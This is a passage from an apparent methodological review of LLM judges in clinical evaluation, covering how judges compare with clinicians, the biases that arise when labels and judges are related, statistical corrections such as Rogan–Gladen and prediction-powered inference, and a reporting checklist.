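Pakull and colleagues conclude that judges differ most from experts where the experts are unanimous. In the scoring tasks, their measure is biased towards that result because it compares the spread of the judge's scores with that of the experts' scores, and a unanimous panel has no spread. The judges' average error in points actually fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose. Pooled agreement can still mislead a hospital, but this finding is weaker evidence of that than the missed errors in the patient letters.

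### Results from medical answers

Li and colleagues reviewed research up to February 2026. In the studies that compared an LLM judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied widely between tasks. The studies used different statistics, including raw agreement, kappa and correlations, so their results can't simply be averaged. *DistillNote* (2025) notes that there is no standard framework for evaluating clinical summaries written by AI.

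Several studies from 2026 are less favourable, although most of them concern answers to medical questions. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with six Rwandan clinicians, who had scored answers to community health workers' questions from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. A judge counted as equivalent on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, was equivalent on four criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

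The equivalence test compares only average scores, so a judge could match the clinicians' average while giving high scores to the wrong answers. The judges flagged none of about 3,000 answers for demographic bias, while local clinicians thought some were biased.

The judges also agreed with each other much more than with the clinicians (average kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.22). Correlated errors among the judges could explain this. But as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, the judges could also have been right and the clinicians wrong, since there was no objective standard for a correct answer.

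In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice when an answer to a patient leaves out something important. The judges' AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, which an evaluation of verdicts alone would count as agreement, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. For example, a clinician objected that advice on exercise in pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge objected that it didn't mention pre-eclampsia.

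One set of results in the same study was much higher, at 0.85 to 0.93, and DeLucia and colleagues excluded it as circular. The answers came from HealthBench, where physicians had written a checklist for each question. GPT-4.1 produced the reference labels by applying the checklists, and the judges under test then applied the same checklists to the same answers. Without the checklists, the same judges reached at most 0.66 against the same labels. Some of the difference may be real, because a physician's checklist specifies what a judge should look for. But the judges were also repeating the procedure that had produced the labels, and the study can't separate the two effects. On another dataset, where clinicians had labelled the omissions directly and an LLM wrote the checklists, the AUC was about 0.5.

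Judges can also agree closely with clinicians but be less cautious. In the German test by Philipp and colleagues, the strongest judges agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other. Physicians declined to give a verdict more often when they found a question difficult. Seven of the nine judges declined in at most 0.51% of their evaluations, and two of the strongest never declined, so a hospital couldn't rely on these judges to pass their hardest cases to a doctor.

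Some studies find higher agreement. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.852 between an LLM judge and physicians on an AI system's answers to patients' questions about surgery. The judge and the physicians sorted the answers into the same four clearly defined categories, which may have made agreement easier.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compares eight LLM judges with physicians on five clinical tasks. The best judge equalled or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other on three tasks, but no model did so on all five. On a set of difficult diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 did so only 28% to 30% of the time. Claude was the best judge of treatment decisions, but its 84% agreement was well below the physicians' 95%.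 Because the best judge varies by task, a hospital has to choose one before it knows which will do best on its own task.

### Whether the judges and the labels were separate

In the main studies, direct contact between judges and clinicians was not the problem. Using the test labels to choose the judge's settings was more common:

| Study | Did the judge's output affect the labels? | Did the researchers tune or select on the test labels? | Was the judge related to the author of the text? |
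|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | No, the physicians' scores came from an earlier study | They held back 40 summaries, but the highlighted judge is the best of many | o3-mini and GPT-4o share a developer |
| Chung and colleagues | No, clinicians' votes decided the labels | Yes, the top figures come from the best search settings | The same model did both jobs |
| Pakull and colleagues | No, the ratings came from earlier studies | Yes, to choose the judges that replaced the panel | Not in the replacement test |
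| Williams and colleagues | No, the ratings came from an earlier study | Yes, to set the weights of the best jury | Some judges shared a developer with the models that wrote the answers |
| DeLucia and colleagues | Not directly, but GPT-4.1 produced the HealthBench labels | The circular results used the same checklists as the labels | One judge had also written some of the answers |

In the Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues combined the five judges into juries in several ways. A jury with equal weights was equivalent to the clinicians on one of eleven criteria. A jury with weights chosen to match the clinicians' scores as closely as possible was equivalent on five. But the researchers had fitted those weights to the same clinicians' scores used in the comparison, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to new answers.

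Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, used a safer method for a judge of diagnostic reports. They tuned the judge's prompts on 80 cases that physicians had rated and held back another 30 rated cases to check the results. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored reports by eight models, including itself. The physician-rated reports came from four other models working together, so the 30 cases can show whether the tuning works for new patients, but not whether the judge misses more errors in its own reports than in those of other models.

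### How clinicians' disagreement limits the results

An LLM judge can exceed the level of agreement between clinicians, because two clinicians who both make mistakes agree with each other less than either agrees with the truth. Researchers often treat that level as the highest a judge could reach.

In the earlier example of 1,000 statements with 20 errors, assume each clinician catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct statements. One clinician labels about 26 statements as errors, of which 16 are real. A second clinician with the same accuracy and independent mistakes has an apparent sensitivity of 50% when measured against those labels. A perfect judge has an apparent sensitivity of only 62%, because it doesn't flag the 10 correct statements that the first clinician wrongly flagged, while a judge that has learned to copy the first clinician reaches 100%.

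A judge that agrees with clinicians more than they agree with each other could be more accurate than they are, or could share the mistakes of the clinicians who made the labels. The agreement figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

Using more clinicians can raise the limit. If three of them vote and their mistakes are independent, a perfect judge's apparent sensitivity rises from 62% to 98%. The gain is smaller if clinicians overlook the same things.

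How researchers settle disagreements between clinicians also affects the result. In the Rwandan study, two clinicians scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than a point apart. The researchers dropped 18 answers they still disagreed on. That makes the reference standard more consistent, but it removes some of the hardest cases, and nobody recorded how the discussion changed the scores. Pakull and colleagues counted an error in the patient letters if either of two oncologists flagged it. This rule is cautious where missed errors are dangerous, but if one oncologist flags something that isn't wrong, a judge that correctly passes it appears to have missed an error.

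When a study has few clinicians, even the direction of an LLM judge's bias can depend on which clinicians are chosen. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians assessed whether 50 answers expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty. They agreed on 74% of the answers (kappa 0.47). All four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. This leniency raises a safety concern, but it would look smaller, or might disappear, if the judges were compared with the other clinician.

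Asking a second clinician to review only the cases where the judge and the first clinician disagree would be discrepant analysis, and it would miss the mistakes they share. The second clinician also needs to review a random sample of the cases where the two agreed, without knowing which cases are which.

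## Study designs and statistical corrections

The surest way to avoid incorporation bias is to get the labels from a source other than a model. This is expensive, so a hospital may instead choose its judge more carefully, or have the judge label every summary and use a smaller set of clinicians' labels to correct the totals. Both alternatives cost less but depend on stronger assumptions.

### Clinicians who label first

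Clinicians should label the summaries before they see the judge's scores, the flags from the software under test or any model's draft labels. This rules out strict incorporation bias and review bias. It also keeps the models' shared errors out of the labels, although a confusing note can still mislead both clinicians and models.

A clinician who reads the summary first may also miss what it leaves out. It is safer to read the record and list the facts that any summary of it must include before opening the summary.

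The remaining assumption is that the clinicians are right, and adding more clinicians doesn't guarantee that they are. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) shows that a larger panel is not always more reliable, and that a panel may rank the worse of two classifiers higher. It advises managers to obtain the objective truth for at least a sample of cases. For summaries, the nearest equivalent may be a slow review by specialists who have the whole record.

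### Planted errors

An evaluator can also plant errors in summaries that clinicians have checked and found sound, such as by deleting an allergy from one, changing a dose in another and reversing the creatinine trend in a third. The evaluator then knows the correct label for each altered summary. The judge should assess the original and altered versions in separate runs. If it flags only the altered version, it has probably found the planted error, but if it flags both, it is probably responding to something else.

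Planting errors in summaries is an easy way to estimate the judge's sensitivity, but only to planted errors. When a summariser makes a real error, something in the record caused it, and the same thing may cause a related judge to miss it. Planted errors don't arise this way, so the judge might, for example, catch 80% of them but only 50% of the errors that a related summariser makes by itself. Having an LLM invent the errors could widen the gap, since it may produce only errors that it would detect.

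Planted errors are therefore better for identifying poor LLM judges than for confirming good ones. A judge that misses half of the crude planted errors is unlikely to do better on subtle errors.

### Outcomes that need no judge

Another option is to test whether a summary is good enough for some practical purpose, which in *DistillNote* is predicting heart failure. The researchers had LLMs write three summaries of each of 64,734 admission notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The "one-step" summary condensed the whole note, the "structured" summary had four short parts on separate topics, and the "distilled" summary condensed the structured one further. The researchers then trained three models to predict heart failure from the full notes or from one type of summary.

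The average AUC, calculated without input from any LLM judge, was 0.938 for the full notes, 0.927 for one-step summaries, 0.921 for structured summaries and 0.900 for distilled summaries, which averaged only 87 words.

The study also used Phi-4, a small Microsoft LLM, as a judge. Phi-4 had written the one-step and structured summaries, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had written the distilled ones. Phi-4 gave its own one-step summaries the highest scores for relevance and usefulness in making decisions, and gave DeepSeek's summaries the highest score for avoiding invented facts. No unrelated judge scored the summaries, so it is impossible to tell how much self-preference contributed to these scores.

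Two clinicians compared unlabelled pairs of summaries for 18 notes, which gave 12 comparisons for each pair of summary types. None of their preferences was statistically significant. *DistillNote* reports a correlation of 0.67 between the judge's rankings and the clinicians', but this was calculated from nine pairs of ranks. When the clinicians compared summaries on invented facts, their first, second and third choices won 13, 12 and 11 comparisons, so one different vote could have changed the order.

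The heart failure labels came from an earlier study of MIMIC-IV, so neither the summaries nor Phi-4's scores could have affected them. *DistillNote* doesn't explain how that study decided who had heart failure. If the earlier study relied on the treating doctors' diagnoses, the labels are not independent of the notes, because the same doctors may have written the notes. The notes also include the patient's medical history, which may already mention heart failure.

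An evaluation without a judge still needs a model to read the summaries. Phi-4 made the best predictions from the two types of summary it had written, and DeepSeek made the best predictions from the type it had written. Phi-4's AUC on DeepSeek's summaries was 0.873. Without Phi-4's predictions, the average AUCs for the three types are 0.926, 0.919 and 0.914, so most of the distilled summaries' disadvantage comes from Phi-4. Phi-4 may perform worse on another model's writing style, or one training run may have gone badly.

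The larger limitation is that this kind of test evaluates a summary for only one purpose. For example, a summary that omits a penicillin allergy can still be useful for predicting heart failure.

### Less closely related judges

A hospital that has to rely on an LLM judge's labels should not use the model under test, or one from the same family, as the judge. This avoids the closest links between judge and summariser, but models from different companies can still share errors or training data. The hospital can check for shared errors by having clinicians find some of each summariser's errors and counting how many of those the judge misses.

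Evaluators can keep a model from scoring its own notes by leaving it out of the jury. If they do this one model at a time, each model is scored by a different jury, and some jurors are stricter than others. As jurors in MedHELM, Claude gave an average accuracy score of 3.9 and GPT-4o gave 4.4. Suppose the third juror's average was 4.2 and all the notes were equally good. Claude's notes, scored by the other two jurors, would average 4.3, while GPT-4o's would average 4.05. Claude would rank first because its jury excluded the strictest juror, Claude itself.

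To avoid this, evaluators can choose jurors with no ties to any model in the ranking. If there are too few such jurors, evaluators can compare two summarisers at a time, scoring both with the same set of jurors unrelated to either.

### Correcting the error rate

If the hospital knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the total. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rules of thumb, such as combining the results of several prompts, instead of modeling the judge's errors.

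Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

It is the earlier equation for the observed error rate, solved for the true rate. The denominator is the judge's *J*.

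Take the summariser related to the judge, with a true error rate of 10% and an observed rate of 7.7%. The judge's specificity is 97%. Suppose the hospital borrows the sensitivity of 80% that the judge achieved on an unrelated summariser, or on planted errors:

$$\frac{0.077 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.047}{0.77} = 6.1\%$$

The "corrected" figure is further from the truth than the raw one. With the sensitivity that the judge really has on this summariser, 50%, the result is right:

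$$\frac{0.077 + 0.97 - 1}{0.50 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.047}{0.47} = 10\%$$

Applying the borrowed figure also makes the comparison between summarisers worse. It corrects the unrelated summariser's observed 10.7% to the true 10%, but the false gap between two equally good summarisers grows from 3 points to almost 4. The hospital therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each summariser.

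Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the clinician-labelled set contains a larger share of errors than the summaries under evaluation. This is useful because serious errors are rare, so a hospital may want to collect extra examples. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues find this plausible when the judge and prompt do not change, but a judge related to one of the summarisers is a clear exception.

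The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose clinicians label 200 of the related summariser's summaries and find 20 faulty ones, of which the judge catches 10. Applying the formula to these labels and the judge's verdicts on 1,000 other summaries gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 18% for the share of faulty summaries. The clinicians' 200 labels alone give about 6% to 14%, so the hospital would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

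Lee and colleagues work out when this correction beats using the clinicians' labels alone. At an error rate of 10%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both, even if it labels an unlimited number of summaries. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

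### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine cheap predictions with trusted labels in a different way. They measure how far the predictions are off on a small labelled set and subtract that from the result on the large set. For an error rate:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's rate on the large set} - \big(\text{judge's rate} - \text{clinicians' rate}\big)_{\text{labelled set}}$$

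Suppose the judge flags 77 of the related summariser's 1,000 summaries, or 7.7%. The hospital picks another 200 at random for both the judge and the clinicians to label. The clinicians find 20 faulty summaries (10%). The judge flags 10 of those and 5 sound ones, 15 in all (7.5%). The judge's rate is 2.5 percentage points lower than the clinicians', so the hospital adds 2.5 to 7.7 and estimates that 10.2% of the summaries are faulty.

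The hospital doesn't have to estimate sensitivity or specificity, or borrow estimates from elsewhere, because the labelled summaries come from the summariser under test. But adding the judge's 1,000 verdicts to the clinicians' 200 labels only reduces the margin of error from 4.2 points to 4.1.

With a poor judge, this method can give a less precise estimate than clinicians' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) presents a version that gives the judge's predictions less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight is about one half, and the estimate becomes 10.1%, plus or minus 3.6 percentage points. Without the judge, clinicians would need about 264 labels for the same precision, so the judge saves about 64 labels, or $3,200 at the Wisconsin group's rate of $50 each.

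#### Correcting a detector's sensitivity

The same approach can correct the accuracy estimate for the error-flagging software T. When T and S shared errors, T flagged 148 of the 200 summaries that S labelled faulty, an apparent sensitivity of 74%. Suppose clinicians label a further 250 summaries, chosen at random, and the results match the true proportions. T flags 35 of the 50 summaries that the clinicians find faulty and 37 of the 50 that S labels faulty. S's labels therefore overcount T's hits by 2 in 250, or 8 in 1,000. Subtracting 8 from 148 leaves 140 hits among 200 faulty summaries, which gives T's true sensitivity of 70%.

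The same correction works for strict incorporation, and the hospital doesn't need to know what inflated the figure to apply it. Under the "either" rule, T had 220 hits among 304 summaries labelled faulty. In the random sample of 250, the rule would give T 55 hits among 76 faulty summaries, compared with 35 among 50 under the clinicians' labels. The hospital would multiply these differences by four and subtract 80 hits and 104 faulty summaries from the totals, which again gives 140 out of 200.

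#### What the correction assumes

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for the correction. First, the labelled cases must be a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones. If clinicians label only the summaries that the judge flagged, or only the difficult ones, the correction will be wrong for the rest. Second, the predictions must come from a model that was not trained on the labelled cases. The paper shows with data on house prices that using the same cases for training and correction makes confidence intervals too narrow. Similarly, a hospital that tunes the judge's prompt on 200 labelled summaries would need to label new ones for the correction.

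The method also treats the clinicians' labels as the truth. If the clinicians see the judge's verdicts first and adopt them in half of the disagreements, the measured shortfall halves and the estimate drops from 10.2% to about 9%. Statistical correction therefore depends on the clinicians labelling before they see the verdicts.

### Tests of the two corrections

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on three pairs of chatbots. They treated human preferences as the truth and used 10% of the comparisons as the labelled set. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. But the roughly 45 human labels in the labelled set would give an interval of about 25 points on their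 own, so the LLM judges seem to have added little or no precision.

The judges' accuracy also varied with the models they compared. GPT-4o-mini's *J* was 0.43 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 when it compared Claude with Qwen3-235B. These are rough estimates from the small labelled sets, but they are another reason not to assume that a judge's accuracy in one comparison applies to another.

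Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when evaluators do borrow it. He used exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
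| Rogan–Gladen, same judge accuracy for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate accuracy for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

The judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen (*J* = 0.38) than for Gemma (*J* = 0.09). Assuming the same judge accuracy for both models made a wrong result far worse, and the result remained statistically significant. Measuring the accuracy separately for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the better model first, but it tripled the lead, and both of its intervals exclude the true value.

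In mathematics, the two models were almost equal and the judge's *J* did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still made Gemma look significantly worse. A hospital therefore can't justify using the same figure for different summarisers just because a small sample shows no significant difference.

### How many clinicians' labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no unbiased correction can more than halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many cases the judge labels. The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts and labelled cases drawn at random.

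For summaries, a judge is "no more accurate" if its labels are right no more often than the summaries are sound. If 90% of summaries are sound, a judge that passes every one is right 90% of the time. The two judges in the hospital's example are right 92% and 95% of the time, so the limit doesn't apply to them, but they still reduce the need for clinicians' labels only modestly. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, 200 clinicians' labels are equivalent to about 280 without a judge if the judge's sensitivity is 50%, and about 450 if it is 80%.

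Dorner and colleagues also measured, on two general benchmarks, how far using a judge could reduce the number of labels needed. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reduction exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. They also report that in earlier studies, adding a judge rarely helped more than increasing the number of labels by 50% would have.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model under test could, at best, reduce the labels needed to a quarter. A judge may have that advantage when checking a stated dose against the record, but probably not when looking for omissions.

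A hospital should account for these limits when planning a study. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who count predictions as trusted labels will collect too few real labels, and it provides formulas for the number needed.

### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis estimates accuracy without any trusted labels. Suppose T, the LLM judge S and a clinician R each label every summary as faulty or sound, giving eight possible patterns of verdicts. The analyst looks for the error rate, three sensitivities and three specificities that best reproduce how often each pattern occurs. The eight frequencies must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

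The basic model assumes that the three raters' errors are independent. If two of them agree unusually often, the model can explain this only by treating them as more accurate. The table shows the result when T and S share errors to the same extent as in the earlier example, while the clinician's errors are independent of both:

| Rater | True sensitivity / specificity | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if T and S share errors |
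|---|---|---|---|
| T, the software | 70% / 90% | 70% / 90% | 79% / 93% |
| S, the LLM judge | 80% / 95% | 80% / 95% | 91% / 98% |
| R, the clinician | 80% / 95% | 80% / 95% | 69% / 93% |

The clinician is as accurate as the judge and more accurate than the software, but is estimated to be the least accurate of the three. The model reproduces the eight frequencies perfectly in both cases, so the analyst cannot detect the error from the fit.

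An analyst can add the shared errors to the model, but that adds at least two unknowns, and three raters don't provide enough data to estimate them. Four raters provide 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, so the model can include some shared errors. The analyst then has to decide which raters share errors, and if most of them are LLMs, every pair might. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* makes the similar point that, without any true labels, an estimate of how closely a human panel's labels match the truth has to come from assumptions.

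Independence is more plausible for tests that work in different ways, but bacterial culture and PCR still tended to find the same cases of whooping cough. When several LLMs read the same record, latent class analysis is a poor substitute for even a small random sample of clinicians' labels.

### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for evaluations that use LLM judges. He asks authors to say whether their results are raw or corrected, to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and to report how much its accuracy differs between the models they compare. If these figures look bad, he wants authors to weaken their claims instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

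The checklist does not cover how the judge is related to the system under test, or what clinicians saw before they labelled. The list below, which is not an existing standard, adds those points. It adapts STARD items and QUADAS-3 questions to gold labels from an LLM, and item 8 comes from Fiedler.

1. The target condition, including whether "error" means disagreement with the record or anything that would mislead the next doctor.
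2. The judge's name, version, settings and full prompt, with the rule for combining verdicts if there were several judges (STARD item 10b).
3. The reason for using a model's labels instead of clinicians' (STARD item 11).
4. Any part the system under test played in the labels, such as drafting them, voting on them or choosing which cases to keep, and any part the judge played in training the system or filtering its output (QUADAS-3 question 3.4).
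5. Any other tie between the judge and the system, including a shared model, family or source of training data, or a statement that the authors could not find out (question 3.4).
6. What the judge and the clinicians had seen when they labelled each case, and in what order (STARD item 13b and question 3.6).
7. The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system under test, with confidence intervals, the number of clinician-labelled cases and how the authors selected them (question 3.1).
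8. Both the raw and the corrected results, with the method of correction and whether the systems shared any of the figures used in it.
9. For an error detector, its two-by-two table against the judge's labels and a second one against the clinicians' labels (STARD item 23).
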